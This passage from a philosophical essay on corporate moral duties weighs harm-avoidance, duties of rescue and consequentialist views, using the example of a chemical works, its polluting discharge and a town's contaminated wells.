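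Endörfer and Larue think that Heath asks managers to know too much. The efficient amount of pollution is often more than zero, since people may prefer cheaper goods and a slightly dirty river. To find that amount, a manager would have to know what a clean river is worth to everyone affected, and only a perfect market would reveal that. Heath has said that this optimum is irrelevant in daily life, because every voluntary exchange is an improvement. Endörfer and Larue object that this standard requires too little of managers, since a monopolist's customers also gain from buying, and two people can gain from an exchange that hurts a third.

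The objection is a good one against anyone who expects managers to find the exact optimum, but the managers of the works can see that they should fit the filter without finding it. Even if they had overestimated the damage threefold, the filter would still be worth its £1m.

Endörfer and Larue propose that firms should avoid only those market failures that foreseeably do serious harm, and they add a ban on discrimination. They condemn negative externalities because these leave third parties worse off without consent or compensation. This probably explains better what is wrong with the discharge, but it is very close to an ordinary duty not to harm.

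Heath accepts that a company that followed all his rules while its rivals ignored them would soon go out of business. He regards this as an excuse, not a justification, and Blunden notes that it excuses only firms that are trying to bring the others into line, for example by supporting regulation. The works, which earns £10m, could hardly claim that a £1m filter would ruin it. A competitor that earns £0.5m might have the excuse, as long as it was not lobbying against a law that would make everyone fit filters.

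### Equality

Heath thinks justice involves equality as well as efficiency. He assigns efficiency to markets and leaves equality mainly to the state, which can redistribute income through taxes. Abraham Singer objects that states often do this badly. He calls the results *justice failures*, which include governments that serve special interests, unequal enforcement of rights and opportunities, and a distribution of wealth that leaves some people without a decent share. Singer argues that where the state has failed in these ways, managers have duties to reduce the injustice as well as to avoid exploiting market failures, partly because large companies have the power to make a difference.

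Blunden sorts Singer's duties by how they would affect efficiency. Heath can already accept some of them, such as a duty not to lobby for subsidies, because such lobbying wastes resources whatever it does to democracy. Other duties do not affect efficiency, such as a duty not to use the company's money to influence politics when doing so brings no competitive advantage. Blunden would add these to Heath's list. He would leave out duties that divert resources from competition or distort prices, because the state can usually promote equality with less waste. He acknowledges that someone who cares more about equality might think the loss of efficiency worth accepting.

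Under this compromise, the works apparently has no duty to supply the town with water, even if the government does nothing, because the £0.2m could have gone into better equipment. But a single gift does not raise the cost of making another tonne of chemicals, so it should have little effect on prices. Blunden's reason for keeping redistribution out of markets is therefore a strong objection to setting prices according to need but a weak one to sending a few tankers.

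Selling the water is different, because if the works is the only supplier within reach, it has a monopoly, and Heath would expect it to show restraint. Suppose it charged the town £3m, and the townspeople had to buy the same amount at any price. The extra £2.8m would be a transfer, like the price cut, and not a waste. Most people would still call the charge extortion, for reasons that have little to do with efficiency.

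### Whose duties they are

In his earlier work, Heath treated his rules as a professional code for managers. Von Kriegstein doubts that a manager's role includes looking after the market as a whole. A football tournament may exist to entertain spectators, but the players will probably entertain them less if they stop trying to win. He thinks the duty not to exploit market failures falls first on the shareholders, because they are the ones who seek to gain from competition. Managers inherit the duty because nobody may hire another person to do what he may not do himself. A manager who leaves out the filter therefore can't claim that loyalty to the owners required it.

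This removes a convenient excuse, but a pension saver who has never heard of the factory seems unlikely to have the original duty to fit a filter. Von Kriegstein mentions a simpler possibility, that the duties apply to everyone who trades in a market. Endörfer and Larue prefer this view because, even if managers behaved well, markets would not be efficient if everyone else exploited market failures.

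Heath's *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023) is closer to their position, since it covers the obligations of economic actors in general, both between firms and within them. He reduces his ten rules to four duties: to avoid anti-competitive practices and use market power with restraint, to minimise negative externalities, not to create or exploit gaps in information, and not to make contracting more costly. He also says more about why people should accept markets. He argues that competition produces so much more to share that people can reasonably accept less equality in return.

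Pouryousefi (2023), in a review of Heath's book also titled *Ethics for Capitalists*, objects that Heath offers little support for his claim that people do accept this. Heath says that if the argument from agreement fails, his approach can rest on rule-consequentialism, the view that the right rules are those with the best results. That would change why the works owes the town a filter. Terms of agreement have to be acceptable to the people who live with the dirty river, whereas a rule with the best results may leave some of them worse off. A rule that makes firms spend £1m to prevent £4m of damage would pass either test. But a rule that makes them spend £0.2m on water for people who have nothing to drink might well have good results too, and Heath would need a further argument to exclude it.

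## The view that firms also owe help

Defenders of the positive-duties view hold that the chemical works must send the town water, but their reasons differ. Some think that firms, like people, have a duty of rescue, which arises in an emergency and ends with it. Others think that firms have a standing duty to advance people's basic rights, such as the rights to water and health care, even when there is no emergency. One can accept the first duty and reject the second, which is harder to defend.

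### The Kew Gardens principle

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in Kew Gardens, New York. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had seen or heard the attack and done nothing. The number was grossly exaggerated, but the story led many people to wonder when a bystander has to act. In a 1972 guide to ethical investment for universities, John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann answered that everyone must avoid injuring others and correct any injury they cause. They added that someone who has caused no injury may still have to help, depending on how great the need is, how close they are to it, whether they can help and whether they are the last resort. Simon and his colleagues called this the *Kew Gardens principle*.

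Closeness here depends largely on knowledge. A neighbour who hears screams from across the street is closer than one who is asleep next door. The last condition is the hardest to apply, because each neighbour may assume that somebody else has phoned the police. The wells are an easy case because the townspeople have nothing to drink, the managers know it and have water to send, and no other supplier is within reach. If the army could deliver water by the evening, the managers would have less reason to send it, though they ought to check that the army was coming.

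Hsieh has applied the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle of rescue to companies. The principle can require a moderate sacrifice as well as a slight one. In a talk reported by the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, he recommended it to managers because it lets them deal with the rescue first and then return to business, instead of constantly weighing everyone's interests against each other. He added that rescue has a built-in limit, so a company need not change its purpose.

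That limit does not cap the total cost of many rescues. Members of Hsieh's audience asked whether rescues add up, and how a company should choose between AIDS patients and the victims of a tsunami. A passer-by may meet one drowning child in a lifetime, but a large company can find people in mortal danger every day. If each rescue cost £0.2m, fifty would use up the works' £10m profit, although no single one would be a great sacrifice. So anyone who thinks that firms have a duty of rescue has to limit the total cost as well as the cost of each rescue.

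### AIDS drugs

The AIDS epidemic made this problem pressing. According to figures Hsieh gave, AIDS was killing about 2.2 million people a year in sub-Saharan Africa in the early 2000s, and activists were demanding that drug companies cut their prices to what people there could afford. The business ethicist Thomas Dunfee addressed the companies' situation in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?* (2006). He argued that a firm with a unique ability to rescue the victims of a catastrophe must devote substantial resources to helping them.

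Dunfee also proposed a formula for the minimum a firm should spend. It is the largest of four figures: the firm's spending on social initiatives in its most recent year, its five-year trend, its industry's average and its country's average. The firm may spend less if it is in financial trouble, and it may keep supporting other causes if the case for them is equally compelling. Suppose a drug company spent £30m last year, its trend points to £35m, and a company of its size would spend £40m at the industry's average rate and £25m at the country's. It then owes AIDS patients at least £40m.

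Dunfee's formula gives managers a number they can plan with, and it is unlikely to ruin any firm. But the number doesn't depend on how much help the patients need. If an industry has always given little, its members may owe little, and a firm that has been generous may owe more than a rival that has not. Dunfee calls the figure a minimum, so he could say that some firms should do more, but then the formula doesn't settle how much is enough.

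Dubbink (2016), in *The Bystander in Commercial Life*, discusses the example Dunfee used to support his argument. An allergist is visiting a children's farm on his day off, with a bag full of medicines, when bees sting a group of children and several have life-threatening reactions. The doctor must help, and Dunfee thought the drug companies were in a comparable position. Dubbink agrees about the doctor but doubts that it matters whether his abilities are unique. The other visitors must do something too, such as phoning the parents or calming the children. He also sees no reason to wait for a catastrophe, since one person in mortal need is enough to call for a rescue.

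Both points seem right, but they extend the duty to others without releasing the drug companies from it. The doctor is the only visitor with the skill to give the injections, so that part of the rescue still falls to him.

### Rescue or beneficence

Dubbink's larger objection is that a duty of rescue does not apply to problems like an epidemic. A *bystander*, in his sense, has a duty to respond to a bad situation but is not to blame for it. The duty of rescue is strict, so a bystander who does nothing while a child drowns in front of him acts wrongly. But Dubbink thinks it applies only where there is *subjective urgency*, meaning that the bystander realises the harm will happen unless he himself acts now. Someone who confronts child labour, mass poverty or an epidemic is not in that position. Anything he could do without giving up his ordinary life would make hardly any difference. He also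 cannot point at the problem itself, only at something that represents it, as a photograph of a drowned boy on a Turkish beach represented the refugee crisis of 2015.

Dubbink concludes that the duty in such cases is one of beneficence. Following Kant, he treats this as an *imperfect duty*, which requires people to take others' good seriously when deciding what to do but does not require a particular decision. A person who walks past a beggar, even for poor reasons, does no wrong on that occasion, but he would do wrong if he made it a principle never to consider other people's needs.

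This is meant to answer the claim that companies must be free to ignore the world's disasters because they would otherwise be overwhelmed. Beneficence cannot overwhelm anyone, since it leaves the decisions to the giver. It does rule out the attitude that business is only about profit, and Dubbink denies that a drug company could do its duty in the AIDS crisis by giving money to the local opera house. Yet nobody else is entitled to accuse the company of wrongdoing in a particular case, though customers who think it stingy may shop elsewhere.

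This seems too lenient. A patient in an epidemic who will die this year without a company's tablets is in much the same position as the child in the pond. Suppose a lifeguard sees a ferry sink with 500 people on board. She cannot save most of them, but it would be strange if she had to save a lone swimmer but could choose whether to save any of the 500. She must still start saving people, though the number affects when she may stop. Dubbink also objects that a yearly contribution, which Dunfee favours, has little to do with what a bystander should do here and now. But people with HIV need drugs for life, so a company that takes on their rescue has to budget for it.

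The wells are not an overwhelming problem. The works can supply the water at once for 2% of a year's profit, and the people will go thirsty if it does not. The works therefore has a duty of rescue even by Dubbink's standards.

### Why drug companies?

Chang (2006), in *Who's in the Business of Saving Lives?*, argues that if being able to save lives creates a duty, there is no good reason to single out drug companies. Other rich companies, such as Nike, could save lives with their money. She objects that a moral theory has to treat everyone in the same position alike, but people who demand free medicines from drug companies rarely demand anything comparable from other companies. She does not deny that someone has a duty to save people in poor countries.

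Chang considers several supposed differences between drug companies and other companies. Drug companies make products that save lives, but so would McDonald's in a famine or Coca-Cola in a drought. They benefit from publicly funded research, but so do computer and aerospace companies, and any debt would be to the public that funded it rather than to patients abroad. They could let poor countries copy their drugs without losing sales there, but agricultural companies could do the same with patented crops that contain extra vitamins. People whom drug companies leave to die may see no reason to respect their patents, but they have no more reason to respect the property of other companies that do the same. The large drug companies had an average profit margin of 17.9% in 2002, the highest of any American industry, but other industries may overtake them. A company could also meet a duty based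 only on high profits by giving to starving artists instead of patients.

The McDonald's example supports the view that firms owe help. If McDonald's had the only food within reach of starving people, it should share it. Friedland (2015) recalls in *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist* that after Hurricane Katrina, Wal-Mart distributed bottled water and FedEx provided emergency communications. Each did what it was equipped to do. The same rule can apply to every company and still require drug makers to provide drugs in an epidemic, because they have them.

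Saving the same patients may also be a small sacrifice for a drug company but a large one for a bank. The bank would have to pay the company's price for a patented drug, while the company would give up only the cost of making and delivering the extra tablets, as long as the patients could not have bought them anyway.

Chang anticipates part of this reply. She says that even if only one company makes a drug, others can still be responsible for getting it to patients, for example through government subsidies. That is true, and it suggests that the duty to act and the duty to pay can fall on different parties. If the works is the only company that can get water to the town tonight, it must send it, but the government or other firms in the area might fairly repay some of the £0.2m.

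### River blindness

The best-known corporate rescue began in 1987, when the American drug company Merck promised to give away ivermectin, a drug for the parasitic disease river blindness, to everyone who needed it for as long as they needed it. Merck had found no government or aid agency willing to buy the drug, so it had good reason to think that it was the last resort. It could also easily afford to help, since ivermectin was already a very profitable medicine for animals.

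Ivermectin kills the worm's larvae but not the adult worms, which can live for more than a decade. People therefore have to take it at least once a year for many years, and Merck is still giving it away. The programme now provides hundreds of millions of treatments a year, many of them for a second parasitic disease, lymphatic filariasis. The donation costs Merck less than the billions of dollars the tablets would be worth at commercial prices, because the patients could never have paid those prices and the tablets cost much less to make. Health ministries, charities and village volunteers also help by delivering the drug, and foreign donors have paid much of the delivery cost.

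By 2016 the World Health Organization had verified that Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Guatemala had eliminated river blindness. Niger followed in 2025, the first African country to do so. Most people at risk live in other African countries, where treatment continues.

The programme shows that one company's decision can make a large difference to a problem that no company could solve alone, which Dubbink's account makes easy to overlook. The built-in limit may also do little to protect a rescuer, since a promise made in 1987 is still costing Merck money. It is harder to say whether Merck had a duty to make the promise. People praise it as if Merck did more than it had to, but that doesn't settle the question, because they also praise a passer-by who pulls a child out of a pond, even though it would have been wrong for him to walk on.

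### Rescuers with a past

A duty of rescue is less clear when the danger comes from a high price. Wolitz (2019), in *A Corporate Duty to Rescue*, argues that American directors have the legal discretion to rescue patients who cannot afford their companies' medicines, but that it is uncertain what the moral duty demands of them. According to Zack Buck's review in Jotwell, an online law journal, Wolitz looks for five features: a person in need of rescue, someone able to provide it, an emergency, a significant benefit to that person and a minimal cost to the rescuer. Many patients do not fit this pattern neatly. Someone who struggles to pay for insulin every month is in constant difficulty rather than a sudden emergency, and lowering the price for everyone like her may cost the company a great deal.

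Drug companies already donate medicines, reduce prices for some patients and license other firms to make their products. Wolitz doubts that such programmes fulfil a duty of rescue, because companies run them for business reasons or as optional charity. Motive alone should not determine whether a company has fulfilled the duty. A man who saves a child in the hope of a reward has still done what he had to do, even if he deserves less praise. But motive can affect who gets help and for how long. A company that gives away medicine to improve its reputation may favour patients who bring it good publicity, and may stop giving when the publicity ends.

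Wolitz's most important point is that a duty of rescue depends on who can help now, not on what they did before. If a company has kept its prices high by unfairly excluding competitors, or has lobbied for rules that keep them high, it is partly responsible for its patients' trouble. It may owe them redress, and a donation programme would make it look like a benefactor instead. Similarly, if the works had polluted the wells itself, photographs of its tankers arriving in the town would be misleading.

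Friedland thinks that companies' duty to assist extends to slow-moving problems such as climate change and obesity, and that large food companies should help by selling more wholesome food. But a company that has spent years marketing cheap food full of fat and salt has helped to cause the problem, so it seems odd to call it a bystander.

### A standing duty to advance rights

A duty of rescue is a poor fit for most deprivation, which is chronic. Hsieh suggested another ground for help in the talk at Wharton. He held that if some parties to an exchange are far above a minimum level of well-being and others are below it, the better-off should help the others get closer to it. His example was Ikea, which bought carpets from a poor region of India and worked with UNICEF to set up more than a hundred schools there. But this principle covers only people a company trades with, so it would not cover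 the town.

Bilchitz argues that firms also have positive duties to help. He answers the argument from autonomy by saying that people cannot run their own lives without food and other necessities, and he uses the same point to support these duties. A child who gets just enough food to survive may suffer lasting damage to her mental development, and a starving adult may be too weak to move around. Anyone who wants to leave companies alone because autonomy is valuable should therefore also want people to have what they need to develop and keep it.

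This shows that somebody should provide these things, but most people would say this is the state's job. Bilchitz points out that the state gets its money by taxing people and companies, though he admits that this supports only a duty to contribute to the state's work. His better answer is that what a state can do depends partly on companies, which hire away its capable officials and set the prices at which its hospitals buy drugs. Some states also lack the money, the administration or the will to meet their people's needs. Bilchitz argues that it makes no sense to assign duties only to a body that cannot carry them out, so companies that can help should do so while the state builds its capacity.

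One worry is that help from firms rewards bad governments. If companies pay for clinics, ministers may spend the savings on themselves. This risk is a good reason to press the government and to choose forms of help it cannot easily exploit, but it would be hard to explain to a sick person why it justifies giving her no help.

Bilchitz also argues from companies' power. Kantians and utilitarians agree that individuals have some duties to help others. It would be strange if people could escape these duties by forming a company, and since a company combines the resources of many people, he thinks there is a case for giving it stronger duties than theirs. Where the help is a gift of money, a critic might fairly answer that shareholders can do their share privately and should not have to pay twice. But a shareholder in a drug company cannot reduce the price of a medicine by herself.

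Bilchitz adds that if companies had only negative duties, leaving a country might sometimes be the best way to meet them. He imagines a supermarket chain with large investments in Bangladesh that wants to avoid unsafe buildings and child labour. Its safest course is to pull out, which would put thousands of people out of work. With positive duties, it would have to stay and improve conditions. The example is a good objection to the view that companies have only negative duties. But the people in it already depend on the chain, so it gives no clear reason to think that a chain with no connection to Bangladesh must go there.

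### Seven steps

Bilchitz uses a case based on real events to explain what companies owe. Thandi is a 38-year-old domestic worker in Johannesburg with two small children. In 2017 her doctors find that she has a form of breast cancer that Herceptin, made by the Swiss company Roche, can slow. Roche's patent on the drug lasts until 2019. In private pharmacies it costs about R500,000 (US$40,000) a year, which Thandi cannot pay. The government's 500 treatment places are all taken. Roche did not cause her cancer, so unless it harms her by enforcing its patent, it has met its negative duties.

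Bilchitz thinks no single rule could settle what Roche owes her. On her side, he considers how urgent her need is, how vulnerable she is to Roche's decisions and what will happen to her if Roche does nothing. On Roche's side, he considers its capacity, its particular function, its own claim to autonomy and what others could do. He proposes seven steps for combining these factors.

1. *Impact.* The first step is to find out how far someone's right is in danger if nobody acts. Without Herceptin, women like Thandi may well die.
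2. *Action.* The next is to identify what would meet the need. Roche could give the drug to the women free, sell it to them at a price they can afford, or sell it cheaply to the public health system, which would give it to them free.
3. *State capacity.* South Africa has a duty to provide life-saving drugs, but it could not buy enough Herceptin at Roche's prices without cutting other essential services. Its health system also has problems of its own. There is therefore a case for sharing the responsibility.
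4. *Specific function.* A company owes more if its line of business makes it especially able to help, and less if others can share the burden. Roche chose to develop life-saving drugs, and while the patent lasts nobody else can supply this one.
5. *General obligation.* If no specialised company could carry the burden, other companies would have to contribute according to their size and capacity. Since Roche can, this step is unnecessary here.
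6. *Alternatives.* One then looks for the action that would secure the right without costing the company too much. Giving the drug away would cost Roche most. Selling it cheaply to the public system would cost it least, because Roche would not have to distribute it, but this depends on a system that works. Otherwise Roche could cut the price in existing pharmacies.
7. *Balancing.* Finally, the benefit has to justify the cost, and the company has to keep some ability to pursue its own goals. The women's need is grave, but Roche invested heavily in the drug and may expect some return. Bilchitz concludes that it must sell Herceptin at a reduced price but, except in cases of extreme scarcity, need not give it away. It may charge more in richer countries.

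A price cut could cost Roche less than one might expect. Suppose the government has a fixed budget for its 500 places. If Roche halves the price, the same money pays for 1,000 places and Roche receives as much from the government as before. Its losses are the cost of making the extra doses and some private sales.

Cutting the price in pharmacies is less promising. Even a 90% reduction would leave a price of R50,000 a year, which Thandi, who scrapes by each month, could hardly pay. If the public system cannot deliver the drug, she may need to get it free. Bilchitz worries that free provision would weaken the incentive to develop new drugs. But companies do not develop drugs to sell them to people with no money, so giving those people free doses should do little to weaken that incentive, provided that nobody resells the doses to patients who could pay. The exception for extreme scarcity may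 have to cover more cases than he suggests.

### How much is enough

Bilchitz argues that positive duties may reduce a company's profits, even significantly if the need is urgent enough, but in general should not force it to make a loss. For the works, that limit alone would allow claims of almost £10m a year. The seventh step should lower the figure, but two conscientious people could follow all seven steps and disagree by millions of pounds. Bilchitz accepts that the test requires judgement and hopes that clearer rules will develop case by case. India's legislature instead requires large companies to contribute a set percentage of their profits. This rule is much easier to apply, but it sets the same percentage for a jeweller as for a drug company.

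A company might also use the excuse Heath allows, that it cannot afford to do its duty while its rivals ignore theirs. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, argue that a firm is excused from an obligation if meeting it would put the firm at a competitive disadvantage, because that threatens its vital interests. They compare such a firm to a person in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where no authority protects him from others. But the excuse works only if companies are persons in a strong enough sense to have vital interests of their own, and Silver and Garofalo think most individuals within firms cannot use it. It would not help the works much either, because one delivery of water would hardly let a rival get ahead.

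Where several companies could help, someone has to divide up the work. Bilchitz imagines that Roche and GlaxoSmithKline both make a drug like Herceptin. Without coordination, they might produce too much of it and compete for the most lucrative contracts. It would be better for each to supply half the hospitals. He would normally leave this coordination to a state agency, but where the state is incapable, he thinks the companies have a duty to set up a coordinating body themselves. This proposal needs care, because rivals who meet to divide up hospitals are doing what a cartel does. An outside body would have to make sure that they cooperated only to share the burden of helping.

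### Who decides

In 2001, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called states the *primary agents of justice*, because they normally decide how to put principles of justice into practice and can make others comply. Companies are usually *secondary agents*, which contribute to justice mainly by obeying the state's laws. This division of labour breaks down where the state is too weak to make or enforce them. O'Neill thought that one should then look at what companies are able to do, and not assume that they can care only about profit.

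Florian Wettstein, who writes on business and human rights, goes further. He regards some multinationals as private political authorities because people in developing countries see them as legitimate, and he thinks this position brings public responsibilities. Friedland replies that genuine political authority comes from a people, whereas companies act mainly for private profit. This is a good objection to treating companies as governments, but it does not answer O'Neill's point about ability, and Friedland himself thinks that more powerful organisations have greater duties to assist.

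In the early 1990s, the business ethicist George Brenkert warned that if companies take on problems such as poor schools and unemployment, choices that citizens should make together will pass into private hands. Companies are used to thinking about efficiency and customers, and they may come to treat public questions the same way. Hsieh's concern about legitimacy is similar, but Brenkert's also applies when a company does the job well. For example, a town may get an excellent school from the works and gradually lose the habit of deciding for itself what a school should be.

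This objection is more serious for a standing duty than for a duty of rescue, because a company that sends tankers for a week decides very little. It also counts more against some forms of standing help than others. If Roche sells Herceptin cheaply to the public health system, doctors and officials still choose who gets it, but if Roche ran its own clinics, it would have to choose between patients itself. Merck supplies ivermectin, but health ministries request it and organise the treatment. In places with no working government, a company may have nobody to leave such decisions to. It can still consult the people who live there and hand over control when a public body is ready, and until then Brenkert's argument is a poor reason to withhold the medicine.

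## The view that only total effects matter

Consequentialists can explain why the works should send the water without deciding what counts as an emergency or who counts as a bystander. They recommend it, like the £1m filter, because the harm it would prevent far outweighs the cost. On their view, whether the works caused the harm doesn't matter in itself.

The best-known argument for taking preventable suffering this seriously comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. A man who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if he ruins his clothes. Singer thought this was because people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also offered a weaker principle, which requires them to act only if they would sacrifice nothing morally significant. The *Study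 Guide* to the essay on Utilitarianism.net uses the weaker principle to argue that people ought to give to effective charities. It reasons that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are very bad, and that people can prevent some of it by giving instead of buying things that do not matter much.

Either principle would require the works to send the water. The stronger one would also require it to keep giving, to this town and to others, until giving another pound would make its owners, workers or customers lose something as important as the good it did. But Singer's argument is about how much people must do to help. Someone could accept all of it and still think that pushing a child into a pond is worse than failing to pull him out. Consequentialists need another argument to show that harming is no worse in itself than failing to help.

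### The bathtub

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, argued against an American Medical Association policy that allowed doctors to stop treating some dying patients but never to kill them. He pointed out that letting a patient die can be crueller than giving a lethal injection because it can take days longer. He then compared two men. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head under if necessary, and watches him drown.

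If letting someone die were less bad in itself than killing, Jones would have at least a partial defence in saying that he only let the boy die. Rachels thought this was no defence at all, and concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die does not matter. He thought people believe otherwise because most of the killings they hear about are murders, while most of the cases they hear about of letting someone die involve humane doctors.

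One can construct a similar case with two property companies. One secretly contaminates a town's wells so that it can buy the houses at a discount. The other arrives with the same plan, finds that a flood has already contaminated the wells, and leaves them that way although it could repair them at very little cost. Few people would think much better of the second company.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to Rachels. In one, Scott Hill argues that the two cases differ in another way, because Jones could have killed the boy or let him die, while Smith had no option of merely letting him die. Hill imagines a third man who finds his cousin drowning and kills him rather than let him die. Hill thinks this man behaves worst of all, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But the man may seem worse only because he is so eager to do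 the killing himself.

Quinn replies with his distinction between blame and justification. Smith and Jones have the same motive, so they may be equally wicked even if killing is harder to justify than letting die. Quinn held that it is, because rights against harm are harder to override than rights to help. To test this, we need cases in which there is some reason to do the harm. Suppose the works has enough clean water for a large town or a small one, but not both. It may supply the large one, but draining the small town's reservoir to save the large town would be much harder to justify, even if the small town ended up just as thirsty.

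Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are equal even in Rachels's own story. She asks what others could impose on each of them to undo the death. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith if that would bring the boy back to life, but not to kill Jones. Similarly, if repairing the wells would bankrupt whoever paid for it, many people would make the first property company pay anyway but be less sure about the second. A consequentialist can answer that making polluters pay is good policy because it deters pollution. And not everyone will want to spare Jones, since he was ready to hold the boy under.

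Kagan's reply is more surprising, because he is a critic of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Rachels draws a general conclusion about killing and letting die from one pair of cases. According to Kagan, this assumes that each feature of an act adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so that changing one feature makes the same difference everywhere. He asks why the features should add rather than multiply or combine in some other way. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of tasty ingredients that combine to form a disgusting dish. Similarly, hitting a man may be much worse than letting someone else hit him, but may be no worse if he has agreed to a boxing match.

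Kagan adds that other pairs of cases suggest the opposite conclusion. Suppose an abandoned mine upstream leaks into the river and does £4m of damage to another town, which a £1m filter at the mine would prevent. The works would save the same amount by leaving out this filter as by leaving out its own, and the damage to each town would be the same. Yet most people would say that the works has a stronger duty to deal with its own discharge. One pair can't settle the general question, because we could then conclude both that the distinction doesn't matter, from Smith and Jones, and that it does, from the two filters. So Rachels's pair doesn't refute the distinction, and defenders of the distinction can't use the filters to show that harming is always worse.

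### Bennett's analysis

Bennett also thought that harming is no worse in itself than failing to help, but he did not trust pairs of cases like Rachels's. He said that nobody can detect every small moral difference when "the seas of wickedness are running so high". In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) instead tried to define the difference between harming and failing to help exactly, so that people could see whether it mattered.

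Bennett described a vehicle that rolls off a cliff. In one version, John kicks away a rock that would have stopped it. In another, he fails to put a rock in its path. Bennett asked how many of the ways John could have moved at the time would have led to the same result. In the first version almost none would, because the rock would have stopped the vehicle if John had danced or gone home instead. Bennett called John's part in this crash *positive*. In the second version the vehicle would have crashed after almost anything John did, and Bennett called his part in that crash *negative*.

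Described this way, the difference looks trivial. If John is to blame for a disaster, it hardly excuses him that most of his other options would also have led to it. Bennett thought the distinction appeals to people because of the burden orders impose. An order to do something leaves a person only a few options, which may all be unpleasant, while an order not to do something usually leaves many, just as being banished *to* Liechtenstein is more restrictive than being banished *from* it. But this difference in burden does not explain why people treat the two £1m filters differently.

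Bennett's distinction may be trivial even if a similar one is important. In a counterexample by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin waits to shoot if the first hesitates. Nearly everything the first assassin could have done would have led to the victim's death, so Bennett's test seems to make his part negative, though he plainly kills the man. The plant raises a similar problem. On an ordinary morning it runs by itself, and nearly everything its manager could do, from answering letters to going home, would leave the discharge running, so the test would make her part in the damage negative. Bennett argued separately that killing is no worse than letting die, but he first set aside killings by inaction, the cases that the running plant most resembles.

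Bennett also rejected the idea, which Kagan later defended, that a feature could matter in some contexts and not in others. He said that a basic reason always counts, as someone's being lonely and unhappy always counts against a state of affairs. He could say of the boxers that the basic reason is a reason not to hurt people against their will. But then a defender of the distinction can say the same about firms, that damaging the town without its agreement always counts against the discharge.

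Bennett thought that people may give extra weight to their own interests and those of people close to them, so they need not always do whatever has the best total effects. But since he held that harming is no worse than not helping, he had to allow the same extra weight in both cases. If the works may refuse to spend £1m to spare strangers £4m of damage at the mine, then, other things being equal, it may also save £1m by doing £4m of damage itself. Consequentialists avoid this result by denying that the works may keep the money in either case. Anyone else who finds the result unacceptable has a reason to think that the distinction between harming and not helping matters.

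A case of Kamm's raises a problem for consequentialists too. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto another track, where it would kill five others. If harming were no worse than failing to help, it should not matter whether he turns it, but Kamm thinks he clearly must not. Similarly, if the works could open a gate and send the flood to another town of the same size, total effects would give it no reason either way. A consequentialist may reply that diverting floods causes lawsuits and fear, which is probably true but does not seem to be the main reason to keep the gate shut.

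### Good effects and good aims

The view that only total effects matter does not imply that managers should try to add them up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consequentialists defend running companies for their shareholders as more efficient than running them in any other way, partly because managers who lack one clear, measurable goal have more opportunity to serve themselves. For example, a manager allowed to spend the company's money on whatever does the most good might favor an opera house because her husband sings there.

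But managers who seek only profit will not fit the filter unless a law or tax gives them a reason to, so the argument works best when governments correct market failures. Waheed Hussain objects that requiring all firms to aim at one thing leaves people too little room for their own economic projects. This objection would apply at least as strongly to a rule that every firm must aim at the greatest total good.

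### Adding up a firm's effects

For at least a decade, researchers have tried to put prices on what companies do to the environment. Some have proposed adding lines for these effects to the ordinary income statement. The works' accounts might then show £10m of profit plus £3m of benefit to the shops, minus £4m of harm to the river, for a total of £9m.

The directors could not use the £9m figure to defend the discharge, even to a consequentialist. Consequentialists compare what a firm does with the best it could have done, and with the filter the balance would be £12m. A positive balance suggests at most that the works is better than nothing. The £9m is also unreliable. It leaves out what customers gain and what the workers would have earned and spent if the works had never opened, and it counts all the shops' takings as benefit.

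Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages*, priced one kind of damage for 14,879 listed companies, making up more than 80% of the value of the world's stock markets. They multiplied each company's direct greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 by the *social cost of carbon*, an estimate of the harm one more tonne of carbon dioxide does through effects such as storms, ruined crops and deadly heat. They mostly used the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $190 a tonne. They then divided each company's damage by its operating profit.

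The damage averaged about 44% of profits worldwide and 18.5% in the United States, though a few heavy polluters raise these averages. It ranged from 0.1% of profits at the tenth percentile to 85.8% at the ninetieth. Utilities, materials, energy and transport accounted for 89% of the total damage, but companies in the same industry differed widely. In energy, the damage ranged from 4.5% of profits to 383% between the same percentiles. Greenstone and colleagues calculated that if every company above its industry's median came down to the median, total emissions would fall by more than 70%.

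These figures depend on several choices. Only 31% of the companies reported their emissions, and a data firm estimated the rest with a model. The Obama administration's social cost of carbon, $51, would reduce the 44% figure to about 12%, while the highest price in the study, $250, would raise it to about 58%. Counting only direct emissions avoids counting the same tonne twice, but it makes a steel company that burns coal look much worse than one that buys electricity from a coal plant. The figures also don't show how far profits would fall under a carbon tax, because customers and workers would bear some of the cost.

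The study measures damage but not benefits, so it cannot show that any company does more harm than good. A power company's carbon damage may exceed its profits while its customers gain far more from having electricity than the company earns. The Associated Press (2023) reported a related warning from the economist Paul Romer, who had just moved from New York to Boston. The removal van's emissions counted against the removal company, but the emissions from his own car, which carried some of his books, counted against nobody. If the company went out of business because of such figures, he would carry everything himself and total emissions would not change. A consequentialist should therefore use the figures to find where damage occurs, and then ask what would happen if somebody tried to reduce it.

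### A gift instead of a filter

Suppose again that the filter costs £6m, and that a £1.5m gift to people in another region would do them £5m of good. The table shows, in millions of pounds, how each choice compares with leaving the discharge unfiltered and giving nothing.

| Choice | Works | Town | People elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the filter | −6 | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| Make the gift | −1.5 | 0 | +5 | +3.5 |
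| Make the gift and pay the town £4m | −5.5 | +4 | +5 | +3.5 |
| Fit the filter and make the gift | −7.5 | +4 | +5 | +1.5 |

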